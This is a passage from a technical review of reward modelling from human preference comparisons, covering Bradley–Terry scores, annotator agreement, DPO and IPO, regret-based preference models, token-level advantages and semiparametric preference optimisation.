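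If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the three scores are equal. If they compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the model predicts that 67% of people prefer A to B, which is nearly right. But it also predicts that only 41% prefer B to C. The scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developers collected as well as on what people prefer.

Developers sometimes produce comparisons automatically by taking the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two models write independently, the reward model's score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's. Suppose the strong model ends 60% of its responses with a summary, the weak model does so 20% of the time, and the responses are otherwise alike. The reward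 model then scores a response with a summary ln(0.6/0.2) − ln(0.4/0.8) = 1.79 higher than one without, even if no reader cares about summaries.

### How much annotators agree

Few public datasets keep several people's labels for each pair. PRISM, for example, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same responses (*Whose Gold?*, 2026). The table describes some of the exceptions, using figures from *Whose Gold?*, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Weighted kappa measures agreement between annotators, counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

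| Dataset | Pairs | Labels collected per pair | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | about 12,000 | 3–5 | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | 9,125 | 3–5 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | 40,476 | 3–5 | 0.89 |

The high values come partly from filtering. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to use a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. This kind of filtering increases agreement whatever the annotators think. If five annotators could only pick A or B, at least three would always agree, so the filter would produce perfect agreement even if they tossed coins. The effect is weaker with a graded scale. Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and the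 removal of annotators who performed badly.

In unfiltered annotations, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs for which every preference was slight or a tie. In a sample of the disagreements, the most common cause was the amount of detail in a response, which played a part in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in a response, which some annotators miss or consider minor, played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most disagreements therefore reflected different tastes or readings of the prompt rather than carelessness.

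People also disagree with themselves. In a retest reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same responses again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this rate if each participant favoured one of the two responses 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but this 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points.

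### Five votes on one pair

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and the developers ask five of them.

| Votes for A | Chance | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | infinite |
| 4 | 36% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 13% | −0.41 |
| 1 | 3% | −1.39 |
| 0 | 0.2% | minus infinity |

A unanimous vote, which happens 17% of the time, implies an infinite gap, and the majority prefers the wrong response 16% of the time. No possible vote count gives the true gap of 0.85. Measuring the gap for this one pair with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 120 people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of one label at 10 to 70 cents, so labeling the pair would cost $12 to $84.

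Developers often reduce the votes to a majority verdict before training, which exaggerates the gap. With five annotators, the majority prefers A 84% of the time, so a network that pools many such pairs learns a gap of 1.64 instead of 0.85. With 25 annotators per pair, it learns a gap of 4.0, because adding annotators makes the majority verdict more predictable even though opinion stays just as divided.

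Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on the majority verdicts in MultiPref and another on every label. For pairs on which nobody rejected the majority's choice, the majority-trained model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every label. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 0.66 and 0.58. Training on every label made the model less confident, but it still treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response distinguished the two better.

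### When finite scores exist

When only two responses are compared, unanimous votes imply an infinite gap between their Bradley–Terry scores. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that larger sets of comparisons give finite scores exactly when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other.

Suppose response A beats B and C, and B beats C. Since A never loses, raising its score always makes the data more likely, so no finite score is best. If C beats A instead, a chain of wins leads from each response to every other, and the best-fitting scores are equal. Ford's condition therefore requires some inconsistency in the comparisons. A single annotator's ranking never satisfies it, because the top response never loses.

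A network can have the same problem, even though it doesn't give each response its own free score. If some setting of its final layer puts every pair in the labelled order, doubling the weights in that layer doubles every gap in score and lowers the loss. Large networks can often fit all their training labels, including mistaken ones.

### What sets the size of the gap

When the labels allow an infinite gap, the details of training determine the gap the network learns. For example, the developer can penalise large gaps by adding (c/2)d² to the loss. For a single pair with one label, the learned gap d then satisfies 1/(1 + exp(d)) = cd. With the same label each time, the gap is 0.4 if c is 1, 1.6 if c is 0.1, and 3.4 if c is 0.01. The choice of c plays the same role as the constant that analysts add to a zero count.

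Stopping training early also keeps gaps finite. Lambert reports that most developers train a reward model for only one epoch, or one pass through the data. If each small training step changes the gap in proportion to the slope of the loss, the gap for a pair with one label keeps growing, but increasingly slowly. Ten times as much training adds about 2.3 to the gap.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, explain why stopping early works fairly well for finding the best response. Suppose every response has its own score and all scores start equal. After one training step, each score is proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. A response that won most of 1,000 comparisons therefore scores far higher than one that won its only comparison, whose score has barely moved.

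The sizes of the gaps are less meaningful because they depend on the number of comparisons and the step size. A response that annotators compared once also ends up well above one that lost most of 1,000 comparisons, even if the two are equally good.

### Responses that annotators rarely compare

Zhu and colleagues show that without these limits, a single comparison can mislead the reward model. In their example, response A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have true rewards of 0. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If C wins, training to the end puts its learned reward infinitely far above A's, and a system that maximises the learned reward always produces C. The 1,000 comparisons between A and B don't correct the mistake.

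Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction after each pass through the training data. If annotators have compared a pair many times, the reward gap gets close to the observed log-odds before the labels have changed much. If they have compared it only once, the label moves towards one half while the gap is still small, so the gap stays near zero.

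The developers still have to choose the step sizes and decide when to stop. Under Zhu and colleagues' equations, any pair with mixed labels reaches a gap of zero if training continues for long enough. A pair with one label ends up with the same gap that a penalty on squared gaps would give, with c equal to the label's speed divided by the gap's speed.

Zhu and colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used the Bradley–Terry formula to generate labels from it for prompts in a public dataset. They then trained three smaller reward models on these labels. With ordinary training, predictions for new comparisons began to worsen after one or two passes through the data, but with smoothing they kept improving. The test can't show how well smoothing works for people whose choices don't follow the formula.

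### Inverting the language model's own probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its starting point is the usual training objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, π_ref. This resembles the problem of an agent that likes to mix its actions, with a penalty for moving away from π_ref instead of a bonus for entropy. The solution has a similar form:

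π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

r(x,y) = λ ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The remaining term, λ ln(π/π_ref), is DPO's implicit reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes how DPO replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with this expression and adjusts π directly.

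DPO thus uses the logit inversion twice, once for the annotators' choices and once for the language model's own choice probabilities. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, λ is 0.1, and 70% of annotators prefer A. The implicit rewards must differ by 0.85, so the model's log probabilities for A and B must differ by about 8.5, which means the trained model writes A about 4,800 times as often as B.

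DPO multiplies the starting odds of A over B by (p/(1−p)) to the power 1/λ. If p is 1, the odds are infinite for any λ. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that the penalty for leaving the starting model loses its effect as preferences become nearly certain. Sparse labels make this problem common. A pair with one label always looks certain, and a pair with a true 70/30 split looks certain 17% of the time when five people vote, because all five agree. A separate reward model that stopped training early gives A and B rewards that differ by a finite amount, so λ can still limit how far the language model moves. With DPO, developers have to rely on stopping the language model's own training early.

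Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. In Raheja and Pochhi's version, the loss for each label is (g − 1)², where g is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If a share p of annotators prefers A, the reward gap between A and B that minimises the average loss is 2p − 1. This gap is 0.4 for a 70% majority, 0.98 for 99% and 1 for a unanimous vote, compared with 0.85, 4.6 and infinity under the logit model. With IPO, a unanimous vote multiplies the odds of A by about 22,000 if λ is 0.1 but only 2.7 if λ is 1, so the penalty again limits how far the odds change.

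IPO still can't measure how strong a preference is from one label, because it sets the same target of 1 for weak and strong preferences. It also effectively uses a different link function (the function that turns a difference in value into a probability of preference), under which gaps in value don't always add. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, both gaps are 0.8. The gap between A and C should then be 1.6, but it can't exceed 1.

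### One-sided preferences and unseen pairs

If people have compared A with B and B with C, a Bradley–Terry model can predict the result for A and C by adding the two score gaps, even if nobody compared that pair. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that such predictions can be fragile when preferences are one-sided.

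Xu and Kankanhalli's theorem covers any model in which the probability of preference is a smooth, symmetric and increasing function of the difference in scores. The curve is almost flat near probabilities of 0 and 1, so a tiny change in probability there means a large change in the score gap. The model adds two such gaps to predict a third comparison. If the gaps have opposite signs and nearly the same size, their sum falls in the steep middle of the curve, and the predicted probability changes a great deal. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that there is no limit to how sensitive the prediction can be to such a tiny change.

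In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, 2% of people prefer B to C, a gap of −3.89. If 98.01% prefer A to B, that gap is 3.90, the two nearly cancel, and the model predicts that 50% prefer A to C. If 99.99% prefer A to B, the gap is 9.21 and the prediction is 99.5%. The paper prints 0.96 for the second case, but its formula gives 0.995. Asking five people to compare A and B would seldom distinguish the two cases, because all five would choose A 90% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second.

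Xu and Kankanhalli then used DPO to train the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences between dogs, cats and birds. Every dataset favoured the first animal over the second in 99% of their comparisons. The share favouring the second over the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. The researchers asked each trained model for its preferences 200 times. A fairly small change in the data could switch the model from almost never choosing an animal to almost always choosing it.

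This fits the theorem only loosely. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, as the share favouring the second animal over the third rises from 0 to 5%, the predicted preference for the first over the third rises from 0 to 84%. Some of the large switches happened elsewhere, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and training difficulties caused them. DPO can also cause sharp switches without any one-sided preferences. With λ at 0.1 and a neutral starting model, a 60/40 split in the data produces odds of 58 to 1 in the model's answers.

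Xu and Kankanhalli suggest asking people to rank three or more options. They calculate the share of all combinations of two input probabilities for which the predicted probability changes more than M times as fast as one of the inputs. For M = 10, the share is 0.32% for pairs and less than 0.17% for rankings. This comparison overstates the advantage of rankings, because three options have six possible rankings, so the probability of any one ranking is usually smaller than that of a pairwise preference and has less room to change. The gaps between scores are just as sensitive with rankings as with pairs.

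Rankings have a more direct advantage. Someone who ranks A, B and C also compares A with C, so the model doesn't have to infer that preference from the other two comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi also cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two responses can't reveal the mix of tastes among annotators, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three.

But rankings cost more to collect, and the comparisons within one person's ranking aren't independent. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Lambert explains that mixing these pairs at random into the training data made the reward model overfit, so the developers processed all pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

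### Soft and graded labels

If several people label a pair, the fraction who prefer A can serve as a soft label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) both use such fractions. With the standard loss, training on the fraction is the same as training on every vote separately, as long as each pair has equal weight. Using fractions avoids the exaggeration caused by majority verdicts, but it can't make up for having few votes. If people split 70/30 on a pair, three annotators will still all agree 37% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides more repeated labels, with 31,250 human ratings and preferences for responses to open-ended requests, where several answers may be equally good.

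Developers can also get soft labels from AI systems. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* suggests asking a language model the same question repeatedly and averaging its answers, or converting a reward model's scores into probabilities. This is inexpensive, but the labels measure the AI judge's uncertainty, which may differ from how divided people are.

Graded labels record how much better one response is than another. For Llama 2, Meta's developers subtracted a margin m from the gap in the Bradley–Terry loss and made m larger for stronger preferences. If 70% of people prefer A and every label has a margin of 1, the model learns a gap of 1.43, compared with 0.85 without a margin. The developers' choice of m therefore influences how large a gap the model learns for "much better". According to Lambert, they dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought diminishing improvements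 as they scaled up.

Annotators may also use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one contractor's annotators gave labels that clustered around "better", while another's gave labels that clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, although the second group may also have had easier prompts, with smaller differences between the responses.

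*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) avoids the scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the method treats the gap between C and D as a minimum for the gap between A and B. The two pairs can come from different prompts. With enough such answers, one could in principle learn the relative sizes of gaps without assuming a link function, though the method itself uses the logistic one.

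In tests on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from AI judges, one version of the method predicted preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best alternative. It beat even a version of DPO that used the actual score differences as margins. The more accurate version of the method compared each preference with weaker ones, which made it better at judging close pairs but worse at judging clear ones. A version that compared preferences at random was less accurate about which response was better, but its gaps between responses matched the score differences more closely. Chittepu and colleagues derived the comparisons of preferences from the AI judges' scores, so these tests don't show how reliably people could make them.

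Any of these labels can be right for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique before choosing a response. In leading models, 20–30% of the correct choices came with a flawed critique. Training improved when the researchers also rewarded critiques that made the same main points as human ones.

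Collecting more labels doesn't guarantee a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved the model, while adding pairs checked by people and AI systems improved it steadily.

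## Do human comparisons measure immediate reward or long-run value?

Harold Zurcher's decision to keep an engine reflected what he expected to happen afterwards, so inverting his choice probabilities gave a difference in Q. A person who compares two recordings of someone else's behaviour isn't affected by what happens next. She might add up the rewards in each recording, or she might judge how good the decisions were, given what they were likely to lead to. A developer who fits a reward function to her answers has to assume which of these she did.

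### Two models of the judgement

A segment is a short recording of states and actions. Most methods for learning rewards from comparisons assume that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards in it:

G = Σ r(s,a)

The Bradley–Terry formula, with G as the score, then gives the probability that someone prefers one segment to another.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret instead. Regret measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones available:

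Regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s,a)]

Here Q and V assume the best possible behaviour from then on, without shocks. The best action in a state has Q equal to V, so it adds no regret. Computer scientists call Q(s,a) − V(s) the advantage of an action. The preference probability has the same formula as before, but with G replaced by the sum of advantages, which is the negative of the regret.

If every action has a predictable result and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle cancel:

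Regret = V(start) − G − V(end)

Regret therefore counts the same rewards as partial return, but it also counts how much the segment improves the situation. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two segments of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the segment ends before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −10.

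| Segment | V at start | Partial return | V at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the partial-return model, 73% of people prefer the car that is about to crash. Under the regret model, almost nobody does.

The partial return and regret models also treat luck differently. A winning lottery ticket gives a high partial return, but if the ticket was a bad bet, buying it has the same regret whether it wins or loses. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the way the question is asked can influence which they judge.

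### Which model fits people's answers

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to watch a delivery van move around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the trip. An ordinary move cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned the rules, drove the van, and compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. The researchers dropped participants who seemed not to understand the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

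Each model's score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to answers it had not been fitted to. A coin toss scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer a participant gave. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because participants could also call two segments equal.

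A second test used pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. Participants still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's situation more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3), which partial return can't explain.

Knox and colleagues added a second batch of pairs to improve the rewards learned under the partial return model, because the rewards it learned from the first batch alone led the van to do worse than one moving at random. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with all the data, but the regret model did so more often with samples of about 18 to 90 preferences.

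But the participants also knew the goal and had practised reaching it, so they could see where a segment was leading. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, and they are less likely to be able to when comparing, say, two halves of an unfamiliar medical treatment.

Partial return has another weakness, which more data can't fix. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so preferences between them stay the same. In the engine problem, the constant was harmless because the problem never ended. In the delivery game, adding $2 to every reward would turn a cost of $1 a move into a gain of $1, and the van would do best never to arrive. Under the regret model, this change would alter people's preferences because it alters which moves are best. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on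 regret always determine the best behaviour.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but the developer assumes they judge by partial return. The score she fits to each step then estimates that step's advantage, but she uses it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines how much harm this does.

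Treating the advantage as a reward does no harm if the estimate is exact. The best action in every state scores 0 and the others score less, so at any discount factor, no plan can total more than 0, and always taking the best action achieves 0. The advantage is the true reward plus a shaping term, with Φ = −V. Using it as the reward can even help, because the immediate score already includes the long-run consequences. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm found good behaviour faster with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

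The guarantee applies only while the environment stays the same. The reward ln π from the engine problem is also an advantage, because it equals Q − V. Using it led to the wrong prediction that sturdier engines would change nothing.

Estimation errors can also do harm. Suppose the best move in every square of the delivery grid scores 0.1 instead of 0. A program that takes the highest-scoring move each time still drives correctly. But a program that maximises the total score gains 0.1 on every move, so it scores more by driving in circles than by arriving. If the best moves score −0.1, it scores more by ending the task early, which is harmful when it should continue. Comparisons of equally long segments can't correct either error, because a constant added to every move's score cancels out.

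Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of program in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids. The programs performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best closed loop's total score correctly predicted which program did better. The hypothesis behind this prediction came from studying 90 small grids, apparently the same ones, so it may predict less well elsewhere.

One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state. This removed the difference between the programs on all 90 grids, but it could change which behaviour is best if people had judged by partial return. Knox and colleagues prefer to include segments that run past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for every step after the end. This moves the best scores closer to zero without assuming that either model is right.

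### Whole answers and conversations

The distinction disappears when people compare two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers start from the same state and nothing follows them, so they differ in regret by as much as they differ in reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method of fine-tuning language models on human feedback can be derived from either a reward or a regret model of preferences.

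The distinction also matters in conversations. Suppose a user asks for a rental contract. One reply drafts it immediately, guessing the details, and another asks which country the flat is in. An annotator may prefer the draft if they judge what the reply delivers now, or the question if they consider the rest of the conversation.

According to Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper, the developers of ChatGPT and of Sparrow, another chatbot, trained their systems as if each reply were a separate task with no later turns. This is short-sighted if the scores are rewards, but correct if they are advantages, because the reply with the highest advantage is the best one for the whole conversation. The same training procedure can therefore produce a short-sighted or far-sighted system, depending on whether the annotators judged immediate reward or long-run value.

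Adding up a reward model's scores over a conversation would be riskier, because each prompt's average score is arbitrary. A system trained on the total could learn to steer users towards prompts whose average score happens to be high.

### Scores for single tokens

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is then simply the old text plus the new token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, use this description to work out what DPO learns about each token. With no discounting and a value of zero after the last token, they find

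λ ln[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

The left side is DPO's implicit reward, applied to one token. The right side is that token's advantage, which is its reward plus the change in value it causes.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with either "Canberra" or "Sydney", followed by a full stop. Before training, each city has a probability of 50%. The reward comes only with the full stop, and is 1 for Canberra and −1 for Sydney. With λ at 1, the trained model writes "Canberra" 88% of the time.

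| Token | True reward | Score from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0 | 0.57 |
| Full stop after Canberra | 1 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0 | −1.43 |
| Full stop after Sydney | −1 | 0 |

The two totals differ by 2, as they should. But the score appears at the city's name, where the outcome was decided, even though the reward was given at the full stop. A reward of 1 or −1 at the city's name would have produced the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the probabilities where the reward was given.

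Rafailov and colleagues prove that each reward corresponds to exactly one Q, but the ambiguity remains because token probabilities determine only Q − V. If every token's Q in a given state rises by 5, the probabilities stay the same, but 5 units of reward move from the token before that state to the token chosen in it.

An advantage may be more useful than a reward for locating mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of whole summaries, with no labels on individual tokens. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one. The model's scores picked out the tokens containing these errors. This is promising, but it rests on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

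They also searched for summaries with a high total log-probability under the trained model, which their theory treats as a search for high reward. When they kept five candidates at each step, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-approved ones 10–15% more often. Keeping more candidates made the summaries much longer and worse.

A negative score doesn't mean that people disliked an answer. The average score of tokens written by the starting model is −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model to the trained one, so it is zero before training and negative afterwards. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred answers less likely.

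### Rewards from ordinary text prediction

DPO still needs human comparisons. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained to predict text already contains a reward. A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and applies the softmax formula to turn these numbers into probabilities. Training makes the recorded text as likely as possible. An economist would fit a logit model in the same way, treating the writers as decision-makers and their words as choices. Li and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q and compute

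r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s'), where V(s') = ln Σ exp(Q(s',b))

Q is set to zero after the last token. When the rewards are added up over an answer, the intermediate values cancel. The total reward for a whole answer is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it, plus a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt.

The rewards of individual tokens depend on the level of the logits, which ordinary training does not determine. *LC-ERD* (2026) proposes choosing the smallest reward that fits the data, and says this removes the ambiguity. This rule does select a single reward, but so does using an anchor action, and neither choice is right unless some outside fact supports it.

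Other researchers change the training so that the model's outputs can serve as values. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adds a temporal-difference term to the usual objective, which links the values at successive tokens. *Q-SFT* trains the token probabilities themselves to represent Q. *ShiQ* reports that applying standard Q-learning updates directly to a model's logits is ineffective, which is a reason to be cautious about treating ordinary logits as long-run values.

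Li and colleagues tested their reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their reward picked correctly 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four models trained on preferences. On chat it scored 84.7%, while none of the four scored above 71.2%, but on mathematics, code and safety it scored below the best of them. Qwen's developers had already used preference data to train this model, so the result doesn't show that text prediction alone would be enough.

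The tested score also differs from the one in the theory. A plain log-probability penalises long answers, because every extra token lowers it. Li and colleagues instead gave later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, the weight fell by 7% with each token until it reached 3% of the first token's weight, after about 50 tokens. This limits the penalty for length, but the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the arbitrary level of the logits can affect which answer scores higher.

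The reward also depends on the instructions. When Li and colleagues told the model to answer for an academic audience, its score matched 77% of academic preferences and 53% of entertainment preferences. With instructions for entertainment, it matched 30% of the academic preferences and 72% of the entertainment ones. This flexibility may be useful, but it means the model contains many rewards, and the developer has to choose one.

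### Training on a model's own reward

Li and colleagues also used the reward from a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to train the same model further. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, although it received no new information about mathematics. By the inversion, an agent that maximised this reward plus the matching entropy bonus would behave exactly like the original model. The further training omits that bonus, so it pushes the model towards its most likely answers.

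Suppose the model gives one answer to a question 40% of the time and each of two others 30% of the time. Training it to concentrate on the likeliest answer makes it right every time if that answer is correct and wrong every time if it isn't. Li and colleagues warn that their method could amplify a model's biases in this way. They also argue that repeating the procedure brings no further gain, because the new model is already the best one for its reward.

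Their theory gives only weak assurance about the quality of the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that it assumes the training text records nearly optimal choices. One theorem then limits the error in a predicted preference to Hε/2, where H is the number of tokens in an answer and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For a 500-token answer, this limit exceeds 1 once ε is above 0.004, which makes it uninformative. Most tokens are very rare in any given context, and the log-probabilities of rare tokens are the hardest to estimate.

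By a second theorem, the loss from imitating the text grows at most with H², and the loss after training on the reward grows at most with H. These are upper limits, so the theorem doesn't prove that training on the reward gives a smaller loss in any particular case.

### Agents that act over many steps

AI agents browse websites, run programs and use other tools before anyone judges the result. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes tasks of 10 to more than 100 turns, where the developer must work out which steps deserve credit for the outcome. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO could learn to assign this credit from comparisons of complete attempts.

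The derivation assumes that each action has a predictable result, which is true of adding a token but not of opening a web page. When results are uncertain, the sum of the advantages in a complete attempt equals its total reward, minus the value of the starting state, minus the part of the result due to luck. Partial return and regret can then rank even complete attempts differently.

Suppose an agent compares several airlines and books a flight for $300. In another attempt, it books the first flight it sees and happens to pay $250. A user who judges the outcome prefers the second attempt, while one who judges the decisions may prefer the first. If the developer fits advantages to judgements of outcomes, the agent gets credit for luck and may learn to stop comparing prices.

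*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses a version of DPO on complete attempts to score each step. It treats these scores as rewards, calculates new advantages from them, and combines those with advantages based on the whole attempt. If the step scores are themselves advantages, Knox and colleagues' analysis implies that exact scores would do no harm, but scores that are slightly too high could lead the agent to prolong its work. Tests on online shopping, a visual puzzle and social conversations showed no sign of this problem, as the agents earned higher rewards and needed fewer steps to succeed.

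## How do errors in the preference model affect the trained system?

Developers use learned rewards in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. In training, developers change the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The same error in the rewards can be harmless in one use and serious in the other.

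### Order and spacing

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3, changing the 3 to 300 doesn't change which one is selected. Suppose annotators' choices follow a normal link function but the developers assume a logistic one. With enough comparisons of every pair, both links give the same ranking, so the system returns the same answers.

Training with the penalty weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), as in the derivation of DPO, so the gaps between rewards matter too. Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A to B, and 99% prefer A to C. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of A over C by 99 under the logistic link, but by only about 44 under a normal link scaled to agree with it at 75%. If the starting model writes all three answers equally often, the trained model writes C 0.8% of the time under the logistic link and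 1.7% under the normal one. The difference could matter if C were dangerous medical advice.

An error in the overall scale of the rewards is easy to correct. Doubling both λ and every reward gives the same trained model, so developers can adjust λ until the model reaches a chosen divergence from the starting one. But changing λ can't correct errors in the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. The gap between A and C is 4.2 times the gap between A and B under the logistic link, and 3.4 times under the normal one.

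### Training without a known link function

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how to train a language model without assuming a link function. He keeps DPO's implicit reward, λ ln(π/π_ref), but lets the link be any increasing function. For each candidate model π and each labelled pair, he computes one number:

t = ln[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − ln[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)]

The probability that people prefer A to B is an increasing function of t when the trained model is the best one within a given divergence from the starting model. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the answers affect the choice only through one number, t. The unknown function also includes λ, which only rescales t.

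Two candidate models could fit the labels equally well if one model's values of t were an unevenly stretched version of the other's. Kallus shows that this can't happen if the data compare three or more answers to the same prompt, with gaps of many sizes. The gaps have to add up across the three answers, and only multiplying them all by a constant preserves these sums. The limit on divergence then fixes the constant. The labels therefore identify the best model but not the size of the rewards.

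This result requires that the same link function hold for every prompt and pair, and that the network be able to represent the best model. The comparisons must also cover the answers that the starting model writes, which they do if it wrote both answers in each pair independently. The bound on the trained model's error assumes that the starting model gives every possible answer a probability above some minimum. This is a strong assumption for long texts, because any particular page of text is extremely unlikely.

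Kallus proposes three methods, including profiled and orthogonalised optimisation. Profiled optimisation finds the increasing curve that best fits the labels, adjusts the language model, and repeats. He proves that it reaches the best model with unlimited data, but doesn't establish how fast. Orthogonalised optimisation estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar t, in a way that limits the effect of small errors in the curve. Because the averaged curve can slope downwards, a model that favours the worse answer in every pair fits as well as the right one. After training, the developers therefore have to check against the labels that the model favours the better answers.

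Ranking optimisation compares one labelled pair with another and adjusts the model so that t is higher for pairs in which A won than for pairs in which B won. Its guarantees can be much weaker than those of the orthogonalised method. In one of Kallus's examples, reducing the error bound by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as many labels with the orthogonalised method and a trillion times as many with ranking. The practical version of ranking also uses a logistic formula as an approximation, so it still partly relies on the assumption Kallus wanted to avoid.

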